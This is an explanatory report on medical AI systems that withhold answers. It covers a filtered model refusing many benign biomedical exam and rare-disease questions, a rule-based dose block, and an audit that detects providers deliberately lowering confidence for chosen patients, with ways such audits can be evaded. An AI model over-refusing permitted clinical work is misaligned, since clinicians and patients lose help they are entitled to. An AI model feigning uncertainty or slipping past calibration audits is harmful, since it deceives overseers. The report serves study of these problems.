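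*Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) found a larger imbalance in a simpler task, in which 108 people decided whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket. On ambiguous phrases, people were right 76% of the time with correct suggestions, 69% with none and 42% with wrong ones. At these rates, suggestions would need to be right about 79% of the time to be worth showing, although the gain from correct suggestions could be due to chance. Around half of the people who received suggestions said they had not been influenced by them, so asking clinicians whether a prediction swayed them is unlikely to reveal much.

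The participants rated the abstaining software as just as competent and trustworthy as the software that always answered. This suggests that saying "I don't know" may not damage a product's reputation, though the evidence comes from tasks involving laptops and jackets.

### The effect on later advice

Withholding an answer can also change how people treat the next one. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. For one group, the adviser showed "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. Both groups then received advice on the last two.

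Among the people who rated their own financial skill highest, 53.3% of the withholding group switched to the advised option, compared with 38.2% of those who had received advice every time. Among everyone else, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. All the advice was sound, so the people in the withholding group who rated themselves highest benefited from being more willing to take it.

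Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to mental effort, because self-rated experts found the task less demanding when the adviser sometimes gave no advice. But they estimate that reduced effort accounts for only 2.3 percentage points, so most of the 15-point gap needs another explanation. The comparison group also received advice to pick a different option on two of the earlier decisions, even when their first choice was good. That could have put confident people off the advice, although the researchers checked for signs of this and found none.

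The respiratory failure study showed no sign of the effect found in the self-rated experts, although doctors may still resemble them. Clinicians in the study were 86% accurate on the conditions the model mostly predicted correctly, whether or not it withheld its other scores.

### Does the stated reason matter?

None of these four experiments varied the reason for withholding. Jabbour and colleagues gave no reason. Papenmeier and colleagues told everyone in the abstaining group that the software had not reached a decision on some phrases, and suggested testing different explanations in future. Wolczynski and colleagues told participants that the adviser would give advice when it was likely to help. In fact, the researchers withheld advice at random, but participants could not notice this because they never learned which answers were right.

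A trial may have varied the reason given for withholding an answer, but none has come to light. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research on refusal messages and on how language models word their uncertainty, but they report that none of it measured whether people went on to accept advice. The value of reason codes depends on whether clinicians act differently on "too uncertain" than on "not permitted", which therefore remains an open question.

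A trial could reuse the respiratory failure cases and randomly assign clinicians to one of these messages, which would replace the missing score:

| Message | What it would test |
|---|---|
| "No score shown" | Whether silence alone increases misses |
| "Not assessed: this condition may be present or absent" | Whether an explicit warning stops clinicians from reading silence as "no" |
| "The model is too uncertain" | Whether doubt makes the case seem harder |
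| "A rule excludes this patient" | Whether clinicians ignore a deferral that says nothing about difficulty |
| "Clinicians usually read this better" | Whether praise makes them less careful |

Of two more groups, one would see no AI and the other would see every prediction. The researchers should use a real confidence threshold to choose which answers to withhold, and record the answers the system would have given, so that they could compare the effects of withholding good and bad answers. They could avoid lying to anyone by using cases in which all of the reasons are true and varying only which reason they display. For example, the system might have a low confidence score for a patient outside the product's age range, on a finding that clinicians are known to read better than it does.

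The trial's main outcome should be missed treatments, because the existing evidence of harm is strongest there. Researchers should also time each case and record the clinician's 0-to-100 rating, which could reveal a drift towards "unlikely" that is too small to change the diagnosis.

Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42%, each group would need about 300 judgements on conditions that are present, and more because answers from the same clinician tend to be similar. Each clinician who saw deferrals in the 2025 study made roughly two such judgements, so each group would need at least 150 clinicians. The difference between the effects of two stated reasons might be only half as large, and detecting it would take about four times as many clinicians.

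## When do medical language models withhold answers they could give?

A medical language model may withhold an answer it could give because a separate filter classifies the question as risky. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026 with a filter that blocked most questions about biology. Fable 5 refused 17% of a set of medical exam questions, and three other models each answered most of the refused questions correctly. Several other models almost never refuse medical questions. Aletheia, a diagnostic program for clinics in Uganda, also blocks a whole class of questions, but its developers blocked them because they expected the answers to be wrong.

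### The Fable 5 study

In the July preprint *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) compared Fable 5 with two older Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and with OpenAI's GPT-5 on eight sets of questions. They put each question to each model once, and a program marked the answers against a fixed key. The program recorded a refusal if the provider's system labelled the response as one, or if the text matched a list of typical refusal phrases.

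Four of the sets contain only text. MedQA has medical licensing questions, PubMedQA has questions about research abstracts, and MedXpertQA has specialist exam questions. RareBench gives a patient's symptoms and asks for ten possible rare diseases, ranked by likelihood. The other four include images. A second version of MedXpertQA has images from specialist exams, PathVQA has pathology images, and VQA-RAD and SLAKE have radiology images.

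The table shows Fable 5's accuracy under three ways of handling refusals. For RareBench, an answer counts as correct if the first disease listed is the true one.

| Question set | Questions | Refused | Refusals counted as errors | Refusals left out | If every refused question had been right | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 97.2% | 96.0% |
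| PubMedQA | 1,000 | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 85.0% | 76.6% |
| MedXpertQA, text | 2,450 | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | about 70% | 54.6% |
| MedXpertQA, images | 400 | 8.0% | 73.8% | 80.2% | 81.8% | 67.2% |
| PathVQA | 171 | 41.5% | 17.0% | 29.3% | 58.5% | 21.6% |
| RareBench | 1,122 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 4 of 6 | 99.7% | 27.7% |
| VQA-RAD | 179 | 0% | 45.8% | 45.8% | 45.8% | 41.9% |
| SLAKE | 250 | 0% | 49.2% | 49.2% | 49.2% | 47.0% |

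Fable 5 refused 1,945 of the 6,845 questions. The other three models refused almost no questions, except that Opus 4.8 refused 7% of those in SLAKE. Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that refusals, rather than a lack of ability, limit Fable 5's performance on biomedical questions.

### What leaving out the refusals hides

On MedQA, Fable 5 answered 1,015 questions correctly and 36 incorrectly, and refused 222. Its accuracy on the 1,051 questions it answered was 96.6%. Nobody has measured how many of the refused questions it would have got right, so if it had been forced to answer every question, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 79.7% (all 222 wrong) to 97.2% (all 222 right).

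The comparison with the other models has a similar weakness, because it sets Fable 5's score on 1,051 questions against GPT-5's score on all 1,273. Okonkwo and colleagues do not report GPT-5's accuracy on those 1,051, but their other figures imply that it was between 95.1% and 99.2%. GPT-5 may therefore have done better than Fable 5 on the questions that both models answered.

Fable 5 ranks first on both versions of MedXpertQA even if every refusal counts as an error. On MedQA, PubMedQA and PathVQA, its rank depends on how it would have answered the questions it refused.

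There is good evidence that the MedQA questions Fable 5 refused were not unusually hard. Fable 5 missed 258 questions, refusing 222 and answering 36 incorrectly. All three other models were right on 215 of the 258, which must include at least 179 of the refused questions (81%). Their overall scores imply that all three were right on at least 85% of the whole set. Fable 5 would probably have answered most of the refused questions correctly too, but other models' answers cannot establish that it would have got at least 211 of the 222 right, as a 5% acceptance standard would require.

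On the other sets with refusals, Fable 5 was wrong on 19% of the PubMedQA questions it answered, 34% of the MedXpertQA text questions and 71% of the PathVQA questions. Its forced answers to the refused questions would probably also have missed a 5% error standard. Those refusals would then reflect a limit in ability, even if the filter did not depend on whether the answer would be right. The claim that Fable 5 withholds answers it could give is therefore convincing for MedQA but not for the harder sets, unless a hospital accepts a much higher error rate, as it might for a shortlist of rare diseases that a specialist will check.

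Claude Mythos 5 is a version of the same model that does not include the filters, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Running the 222 refused questions on Mythos 5 would be close to an ideal forced-answer test, but only vetted organizations can use it.

Anthropic has published a comparison of this kind for later versions of the two models. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The same comparison on medical questions would be much more useful to a hospital.

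### Which questions did Fable 5 refuse?

Most of the MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused were about basic science. Step 1 questions, which test what US medical students learn before clinical training, made up 92.3% of the refusals but only 45.1% of the questions it answered. It therefore refused about 30% of the Step 1 questions and 3% of the more clinical ones. On the image version of MedXpertQA, it refused about 29% of the basic science questions and 4% of the others.

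Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases in RareBench, which tests diagnosis, although a hospital using the model mainly for questions about diagnosis and treatment might have expected few refusals. The system blocked each of the refused requests before the model wrote anything.

Okonkwo and colleagues tested several explanations for refusal and found disease type the most convincing. They report that refusal under the original wording was nearly universal in the RAMEDIS subset, which consists largely of inherited metabolic diseases in children. Refusal was much less common in HMS, where the answered cases were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults.

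These figures cannot come from the original wording. Fable 5 refused all but seven cases in the whole benchmark under that wording, so it must have refused at least 92% of the HMS cases, not the 48.8% reported. The subset sizes add up to 1,115 and the implied refusals to 1,011. Both match the totals of a second run, in which Okonkwo and colleagues gave Fable 5 the 1,115 refused cases again in plainer language, without telling it that it was assisting a specialist.

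| Subset | Cases in the second run | Refused again | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 622 (99.7%) | 2 |
| LIRICAL | 369 | 315 (85.4%) | 54 |
| MME | 40 | 34 (85.0%) | 6 |
| HMS | 82 | 40 (48.8%) | 42 |
| Total | 1,115 | 1,011 (90.7%) | 104 |

Okonkwo and colleagues mostly rule out wording as the reason models withhold answers, and warn that rewording a request will fail about nine times in ten. That figure is an average, and the results varied strikingly across subsets. Rewording worked for about half of the HMS cases and almost none of the RAMEDIS ones.

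The study's rejection of other explanations is also weaker than it looks. For example, Okonkwo and colleagues ruled out mentions of early death in the symptom lists as a cause because Fable 5 refused 100% of cases with them and 98.6% of cases without. But when a model refuses nearly every case, no feature of the cases can change the refusal rate much. The second run would test this explanation better, because most of the refused RAMEDIS cases that the researchers reviewed mentioned death in infancy or childhood. The effects of disease type and mentions of early death may therefore be hard to separate.

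Fable 5 put the right disease first in 39.4% of the 104 cases it answered in the second run, compared with 20.9% to 27.7% for the other models on the full benchmark. Okonkwo and colleagues warn that the 104 cases are not representative, but they still take the result as a sign that Fable 5 answers well whenever it answers. However, Fable 5's ten suggestions included the right disease in only 47.1% of cases, a lower rate than Opus 4.8's 56.8% on the full benchmark. Only two of the 104 cases came from RAMEDIS, so neither figure shows how well Fable 5 diagnoses inherited metabolic diseases.

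### How Anthropic explains the refusals

Okonkwo and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the refusals. Either Anthropic's biology filter caused them and was acting far outside its stated scope, or they came from another safeguard that Anthropic has not described. The researchers say their tests cannot determine which is right.

Anthropic's statements support a simpler explanation, that the filter was meant to cover a very broad range of requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, it said the model would for the time being hand over "most requests related to biology and chemistry" to Opus 4.8. Okonkwo and colleagues instead inferred the filter's scope from an example in the announcement about designing viruses. They also compared their refusal rates with Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions in which its safeguards act. That figure is an average over all kinds of use,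 including coding, so the rate on biomedical questions could easily be much higher.

Anthropic was more explicit in August, when *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) said the company had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Its stated reasons were that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that harmful requests can look like ordinary research. Anthropic expected many false alarms, but the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. As a safety margin, the filter also blocked requests that were very likely harmless. Blocking those requests is policy-driven withholding wherever the model's answer would have met the acceptance standard.

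This account explains the basic-science refusals better than the RareBench ones. If the filter covered biology in general, it would probably block a question about receptors more readily than a request for a diagnosis. The filter may have blocked RareBench cases because their lists of metabolic abnormalities resembled biochemistry, but the published evidence cannot confirm this.

Anthropic's system probably recorded the answer to the question that Okonkwo and colleagues left open. *Refusals and fallback*, an Anthropic developer guide from around the time of launch, explains that a refusal normally comes with a category, such as "bio" or "cyber", naming the policy area that triggered the filter. The category can be blank, but when present it is much better evidence of the trigger than a model's own explanation. Okonkwo and colleagues do not list it among the fields they logged. Repeating a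 few hundred of the refused questions and saving the category would probably show which reading is right.

The category could still mislead a clinician. According to the guide, "bio" means that a request could enable biological harm, though beneficial work can also trigger it. A doctor who saw this label after entering a baby's symptoms would know which filter had stopped the request, but could reasonably wonder what was dangerous about the request.

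### Does another model answer instead?

In Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model normally answers when the filter blocks Fable 5, which Anthropic calls fallback. Okonkwo and colleagues looked for fallback by checking which model's name appeared on each refusal. All 1,945 refusals carried Fable 5's name, and they concluded that no other model had taken over.

They were right, but this is how Anthropic's system normally works for software that contacts the model through its API, the interface for developers. Unless the developer switches fallback on, the API returns a refusal attributed to Fable 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains how the apps and the API differ. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that other testers also encountered this behavior. The UK government's AI Security Institute now offers fallback as an option in its testing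 software, which records which model gave each answer (UK AISI, *Fallbacks*).

Whether fallback is switched on could matter more to a hospital than the filter. Without fallback, a hospital would have received no answer to more than one in six MedQA questions. If Opus 4.8 had answered the 222 refused questions, we can estimate from the study's figures that the two models together would have scored between 93.8% and 97.2%, since Opus 4.8 was right on at least 179 of them. Opus 4.8 alone scored 95.0%.

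On RareBench, fallback would have meant using Opus 4.8 for almost every case. Opus 4.8 put the right disease first 27.4% of the time, which is poor but far more useful than a blank response. Fallback can also mislead testers, who may credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers if they don't check the model's name.

### What changed after the study

Anthropic's own apps and API no longer use the filter that Okonkwo and colleagues tested. Anthropic retrained it in early August and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks across its products. The company expected the largest improvement on everyday health and educational questions, such as interpreting laboratory results, and said health professionals would get more help with clinical tasks. Customers using Fable 5 through some other cloud services had to wait longer for the new filter.

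An 85% reduction in refusals on MedQA would lower the rate from 17.4% to about 2.6%. But Anthropic measured requests from its own users, who presumably ask a different mix of questions, so the change on MedQA could be larger or smaller. Rerunning the test would also provide some of the missing forced answers, because any of the 222 refused questions that the model now answers could be scored against the answer key.

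Some of the topics that remained restricted come up in ordinary medicine. The August filter still sent requests that Anthropic considers dual-use (useful for both good and harm), such as some in virology and toxicology, to a newer fallback model, Opus 5. A doctor treating a poisoned patient might therefore still not get an answer from Fable 5, although Anthropic's examples don't show where it draws the line between treating a poisoning and studying a poison. The filter also checks everything the model reads, including attached files and search results, so a passage in a patient's record could trigger it even when the question is harmless.

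Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research tasks, and Opus 5 answered instead. Biomedical research organizations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme.

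Anthropic has added filters of this kind to more of its models. The November version of its *Refusals and fallback* lists them on Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, as well as the Fable models. Fallback through the API is still optional, but most of these models now have a setting that lets Anthropic choose the replacement model. Anthropic has also begun charging for some refusals, including biology ones, to make large-scale attacks on the filters harder. Anthropic says false alarms are now uncommon in the categories it charges for, but the guide gives no rates, so a hospital would have to measure its own.

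### Models that rarely refuse

Fable 5's refusals are unusual for a language model answering medical questions. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, includes 3,600 open-ended answers from each of four models. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the questions, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, o4-mini refused 0.03%, and Gemini-3-Flash refused none.

These rates are not directly comparable with those for Fable 5 because the questions and the definitions of refusal differ. *HealMed* counts a refusal only when the model explicitly declines and provides no useful information, while Okonkwo and colleagues also counted responses that the filter stopped partway through. Still, the gap is far too large for definitions alone to explain, since GPT-5 also refused almost none of the questions put to Fable 5.

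A very low overall refusal rate can hide differences between languages. Of GPT-4o's 16 refusals, eight were in Zulu and six in Swahili, with 400 questions in each language. It refused no questions in English, German, Spanish, Portuguese or Japanese. This resembles Ravikumar's hypothetical model that abstains more often in Swahili, and the cause is just as unclear. GPT-4o may have been less competent in Zulu and Swahili, or its safety training may have led it to mistake harmless questions for harmful ones. The HealMed researchers caution that the differences may reflect providers' policies as well as the models' abilities. Forcing GPT-4o to answer those 14 questions would help separate these explanations, though the sample is very small.

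Models that rarely refuse can still give poor answers. Across ten models that *HealMed* scored for quality, 59.7% of answers in Zulu scored below 3 out of 5, compared with 10.3% in English. Eight of the ten have no published refusal rates, so the benchmark does not show whether they declined any of the questions they handled badly. At least some of them probably answered many questions they should have declined.

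### When a rule exists because the model is unreliable

In the Fable 5 case, the company blocked questions partly because it thought the model's answers might be too useful to people who would misuse them. *Aletheia* (Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that blocks questions for nearly the opposite reason.

Aletheia suggests diagnoses and tests, and runs offline on an ordinary laptop. It is meant for places such as rural Uganda, where one clinical officer may see 80 to 120 patients a day. It uses a small language model with about 3 billion parameters, which its developers fine-tuned on cases of 50 conditions common in East Africa.

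Aletheia will not answer questions about drug doses. The developers expected that the model would readily give a dose for a newborn if asked, and they considered a wrong dose the most harmful output the system could produce. They did not trust an instruction to the model to prevent this. Ordinary code therefore checks the clinician's text before the model starts, and blocks five kinds of request:

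- doses for children or doses based on weight
- doses of sedatives and controlled drugs
- other drug doses
- prescriptions
- lethal doses

The code checks whether the clinician is asking for something and whether the subject is hazardous. A patient history that mentions a dose already given should therefore pass, because it contains no request. In a test with 21 new inputs, the code blocked nine and passed 12, all correctly. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, because a filter that missed one dosing question in five would still catch nine out of nine about 13% of the time, and busy clinicians may phrase their questions in ways the test did not include.

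Blocking a dosing question is a refusal, but it may also reflect a capacity limit, because the model might well get doses wrong too often. The reason code "not permitted" would be true but would leave out the developers' doubts about the model. "The system is uncertain" would be false, because the software blocks the question before the model has estimated its own reliability.

A rule of this kind can make more sense here than a confidence threshold, because Aletheia's stated probabilities differ from its actual accuracy by an average of 27.5 percentage points, and the gap is largest for the most critical conditions. When a model's probabilities can't be used to identify its wrong answers, blocking the whole class may be the only safe choice. The developers distrust the probabilities enough that the screen shows diagnoses in order of likelihood, with bars, and does not present the probabilities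 as the main result.

The evidence that Aletheia gives bad doses is still indirect. Walusimbi and colleagues report that its first diagnosis was right in eight of ten test cases and its first recommended test was right only 20% of the time, but they report no test of its doses. A forced-answer test with several hundred dosing questions and known answers would be easy to run offline. The acceptance standard should be strict. If a wrong dose is 100 times as bad as sending the clinician to a reference book, Chow's rule requires 99% confidence before the system answers.

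The developers should report the error rate for each kind of question separately, as with the age groups in Agarwal and colleagues' study. The model might give reliable doses for common adult drugs but unreliable ones for newborns, and a pooled error rate would hide the difference.

Walusimbi and colleagues argue that a rule in code is easier to test and audit than an instruction to a model, because the rule gives the same result every time and retraining or replacing the model doesn't change it. This consistency is an advantage over a filter like Fable 5's, which let through two of three cases of the same genetic disease, Marfan syndrome, for no reason that Okonkwo and colleagues could identify.

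But a fixed rule can outlast the reason for it. If the developers replaced Aletheia's model with one that gave reliable doses, the code would still block the same questions, and the refusals would become policy-driven withholding. The developers could prevent this by repeating the dosing test whenever they change the model. The block on lethal doses should stay whatever the result, because its purpose presumably doesn't depend on whether the answer is accurate.

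## Can a provider pass off a policy as uncertainty?

A provider that wants to withhold answers about certain patients could do so without a visible age rule or filter. It could alter the model so that its confidence is low for those patients, and the ordinary threshold would then withhold the answers. The log would contain a low score and a normal threshold, so the reason code "evenly balanced evidence" would appear correct. Rabanser and colleagues showed that uncertainty can be artificially induced in this way and designed an audit, Confidential Guardian, to detect it. Their scenario is hypothetical, and they do not report any provider doing this.

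### Low confidence with the right answer

Suppose the chest X-ray program answers only when its confidence is at least 0.90. An unaltered model gives a ten-year-old's clear X-ray a 0.97 probability of no pneumothorax, so the program answers. An altered model still ranks "no pneumothorax" first but gives it a probability of only 0.55, so the program withholds the answer. An accuracy check compares only the top-ranked answer with the true diagnosis, so it finds no difference between the two models.

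Rabanser and colleagues focus mainly on loans and benefits. In their example, a lender marks some applicants "uncertain" and sends them through a long review because regulators would notice outright rejections. A medical vendor worried about liability for missed diagnoses in children could similarly mark children's cases "uncertain", hiding an age limit without having to defend it. The children would still see a clinician, so the harm would probably be smaller than losing a loan, but Jabbour and colleagues' experiment suggests that withholding an answer can lead clinicians to miss treatments.

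An auditor who confirms that the software ran correctly still can't rule out that the provider is passing off a policy as uncertainty. Rabanser and colleagues proved that every ordinary feed-forward neural network has an altered version whose scores differ only for a chosen kind of input, and that altered version also runs correctly.

### How Confidential Guardian works

Lowering confidence without changing the answers damages calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Confidential Guardian looks for the mismatch in five steps:

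1. The auditor collects a reference set of cases whose true answers are known.
2. The provider makes a cryptographic commitment to one model, which prevents it from swapping in another model later but keeps the model secret.
3. The committed model scores every reference case.
4. The protocol sorts the cases into bins by confidence, such as 0.5 to 0.6, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers.
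5. The model fails if the gap in any bin exceeds a tolerance that the auditor has published.

The provider wants to keep its model secret, and the auditor has no reason to trust scores that the provider merely reports. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic procedure that deals with both problems by convincing the auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the committed model produced the scores and that every bin is within the tolerance.

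The provider could also supply the reference set, which would be cheaper. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this for less adversarial settings, such as medical use. But the hospital would then have to trust the company under audit to include the patients whose answers it might be withholding.

### Why the average is not enough

Suppose a reference set has 10,000 cases. The system gives 500 of them a confidence of 0.55, and 460 of those answers are right. Accuracy in that bin is 0.92, so the gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.92 − 0.55 = 0.37.

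The usual summary of calibration, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps across all the bins and weights each by its share of cases:

Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If every other case is perfectly calibrated, the average calibration error is 0.05 × 0.37 = 0.0185. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an average error of 0.01 to 0.03, since no real model is perfectly calibrated. With a tolerance of 0.02, this system would pass an audit of its average error, even though the error in the bin is 0.37, far above the tolerance.

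A bin can hide a small group in the same way. Suppose the 0.55 bin holds 50 children, with 46 right answers, and 1,000 adults, with 550 right answers. The system is right on 596 of the 1,050 cases, or 56.8%. The gap for the whole bin is only about 0.018, but the gap for the children is 0.37. The auditor therefore needs to check every bin separately for each patient group.

Smaller groups make the estimates noisier. Even if the children's scores were perfectly calibrated, the measured accuracy for 50 of them would typically be off by about seven percentage points by chance. A gap of 0.37 would still be detectable, but a tolerance of 0.02 would be far too strict for a group that size. Reducing the typical error to one percentage point would take about 2,500 cases in that bin and group.

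The calibration audit does not replace the forced-answer test. In the first example, the 500 withheld answers have an 8% error rate, which is too high for a 5% acceptance standard, so the forced-answer test would classify them as a capacity limit. But a clinician who saw the confidence score would think the model was close to guessing, when it was right 92% of the time. The calibration audit would show that the score was misleading.

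### What the experiments found

Rabanser and colleagues lowered models' confidence for a chosen group in each of several non-clinical datasets. The groups were willow trees in everyday photographs, white men in a dataset for estimating age from faces, some younger loan applicants with low credit scores, and married professionals in a dataset for predicting income.

| Task | Share of cases targeted | Accuracy before and after | Expected calibration error before and after | Gap in the targeted bin after |
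|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 1.0% | 83.98%, 83.92% | 0.0662, 0.1821 | 0.58 |
| Faces (UTKFace) | 22.9% | 56.91%, 56.98% | 0.0671, 0.1728 | 0.33 |
| Loan repayment (Credit) | 2.2% | 91.71%, 91.78% | 0.0094, 0.0292 | 0.11 |
| Income (Adult) | 8.4% | 85.02%, 84.93% | 0.0109, 0.0234 | 0.09 |

Accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point in every task, so an accuracy check would have missed the change. The loan and income results also support checking each bin, because after the alteration both models' averages would still be within a tolerance of 0.03, but their targeted bins would clearly exceed it.

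The two image models would fail at that tolerance before anyone altered them. Although the researchers had calibrated both models, the average errors were about 0.067, so at least one bin in each must have had a gap that large. The published tables give the gap in the targeted bin only for altered models, so it is hard to judge how often an unaltered model would fail.

The result for photographs is also odd, because the average error rose by 0.116, while changing the confidence of 1% of the cases can move it by at most 0.02. Most of the rise must have come from other photographs, perhaps because the alteration affected the model's confidence more widely than intended. A change confined to the willows would have been much harder to see in the average.

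A provider that lowers confidence by a smaller amount is harder to detect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the deception also becomes less useful, because the targeted cases can no longer be told apart from the rest. With the mildest change they tried on faces, the average error was 0.083, not far above the original 0.067. But the confidence scores of the targeted and other faces overlapped by 91%, so a threshold could not have separated the two groups.

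### The cost of a proof

For the face model, Rabanser and colleagues estimated that the proof would take 333 seconds and 1.27 GB of communication per image on a laptop. They give the same figures as upper limits for the photographs. Loan and income records took less than a second each. Auditing a program that reads laboratory results might therefore be quite practical, while auditing one that reads X-rays would be slow.

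A reference set of 10,000 images at 333 seconds each would take about 38.5 days on one machine. An audit could easily need that many images. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) calculates that an accuracy audit with 10,000 cases can keep the chance of failing a good model, or passing a bad one, below 0.1%. Even then, passing a 5% error standard would guarantee only that the true error rate was at most 9%.

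Proofs are becoming faster, though some of the gains don't apply here. *Bionetta* (2025) cut the proof time for ResNet-18, a small image network, from 270 seconds to 15, but its method uses public model weights and private inputs, and a vendor wants to keep the weights private. *ZKTorch* (2025) extends proofs to more kinds of network, including 3D-UNet, a design common in software that outlines organs and tumours. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that a proof still takes orders of magnitude longer than running the model.

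*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a full proof of one run of the language model Llama-2-7B takes 388.3 seconds, while its own method, which gives a weaker guarantee, takes only milliseconds. The method assumes that models with different outputs also differ measurably in their internal activity. Auditors would need to test this assumption carefully here, because an altered model might differ from the original for only a few patients.

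A hospital could also get some protection from its own records. Suppose the provider raises the confidence scores of the 500 patients during the audit so that the bin looks normal. It would have to change 5% of the reference set. If the hospital had already recorded the live system's scores for k of the 10,000 cases, chosen at random, the chance that at least one would differ is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ,

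which is about 95% for 60 cases. This formula comes from Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, and it applies only if the provider cannot tell which cases the hospital has recorded.

Godinot and colleagues also propose making the provider answer a large set of cases, then using a cryptographic technique that lets the auditor retrieve some of the answers without revealing which ones. The provider would have to falsify many more answers to be sure of passing, which would make the cheating easier to catch. They developed the method to audit whether a model treats two groups equally, but it could probably be adapted to audit calibration.

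### What a pass or a failure means

A model can fail the audit even if nobody lowered its scores on purpose. If a hospital has better scanners than those used for the training data, the model's answers might be right more often than its confidence scores indicate, and this gap would look the same as a deliberate one. Models that are too confident, such as Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues' endoscopy networks, also fail the audit, although excess confidence leads a system to withhold too few answers. The auditor should therefore record whether the scores in each gap are too low or too high.

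Rabanser and colleagues say in their abstract that the audit gives assurance that abstention reflects real uncertainty and not malicious intent. They are more careful in the body of the paper, where they write that a failed audit should lead to further investigation and is not evidence of deception on its own. They also write that the audit could be useful even when nobody suspects deception, because a medical model's calibration can drift and harm patients. They recommend stricter tolerances for medical diagnosis and looser ones for complex data such as images. This advice is harder to apply to a chest X-ray program, because it uses images for medical diagnosis.

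A pass is weak evidence about patients who are missing from the reference set. When Rabanser and colleagues removed more and more of the targeted cases from their reference sets, detection became much less reliable. They acknowledge this limitation, but they still found slight underconfidence after removing all the targeted cases, probably because similar cases were affected too. Random sampling can also miss rare conditions. If one patient in 1,000 has only one lung, a random reference set of 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of including no such patient. An auditor who suspects that a provider is targeting a particular group should add extra cases from that group.

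Luck and colleagues showed that a model can pass an audit on data its provider knew in advance and still behave very differently on fresh data. They propose that the provider commit to its model before the auditor draws the cases. Confidential Guardian treats the reference set as public, so a hospital using it should insist on that order and collect new cases for each audit.

Calibration alone also cannot correct errors in how a model ranks its cases, as Rabanser notes in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025). Suppose a model is right 99% of the time on half of a group of patients and 57% on the other half. If it gives every patient a confidence of 0.78, the scores are perfectly calibrated, because 78% of the answers are right. A threshold of 0.90 would withhold every answer, including those for the half with a 1% error rate.

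The audit's most serious gap is that it never examines the threshold. Rabanser and colleagues do not discuss a provider that sets a different threshold for each group, so this objection is inferred from the audit's design, not from an experiment. Suppose a program answers adults' cases at a confidence of 0.90 or more but requires 0.98 for children. At 0.95, it answers for an adult and reports "uncertain" for a child. If the model is well calibrated, 95% of these withheld answers would have been right, which meets a 5% standard, and every bin passes for both groups.

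The provider may have a good reason to be stricter with children, but it should name the rule in the reason code. An auditor could detect an undisclosed rule by requiring the provider to commit to its thresholds along with the model, or by comparing children and adults with the same confidence score. If the program regularly answers for adults at 0.95 but never for children at that score, low confidence cannot be the reason.

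## What must developers already record and disclose about withheld answers?

An auditor can compare how a system treats children and adults with the same confidence score only if somebody kept the scores. Existing rules are of limited help. The European Union's AI Act will require logs, instructions for users and human oversight for most diagnostic software, but these duties don't explicitly cover withheld answers and don't apply to medical devices until August 2028. In the United States, much of the relevant advice is nonbinding or still in draft. Reporting standards for research address missing results most explicitly, but they have no legal force.

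Retinal screening software illustrates what these rules cover and what they omit. It examines photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which gives a screening result without a clinician interpreting the photographs.

### How the retinal trial counted missing results

Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published the trial behind that authorization in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. If the software rejected a photograph, staff could take another or dilate the patient's pupils. Specialists judged separate, more detailed images to determine which patients had disease serious enough to need referral.

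Of the 852 people with a usable specialist reading, the software gave a result for 819 and none for the other 33. Coverage was therefore 96.1%, and the researchers made it a main outcome alongside sensitivity and specificity. Among the 819, the software detected 173 of 198 people with the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of 621 people without it. (The paper's headline sensitivity of 87.2% adjusts for how the trial recruited some participants.)

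Those figures leave out the 33. How much that matters depends on how many of them had the disease and what the clinic did next. The table shows the possibilities.

| People with the disease among the 33 | Sensitivity if the 33 are left out | If the clinic sends none of the 33 to a specialist | If the clinic sends all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| 8 (the same share as among the 819) | 87.4% | 84.0% | 87.9% |
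| 16 | 87.4% | 80.8% | 88.3% |
| 33 | 87.4% | 74.9% | 89.2% |

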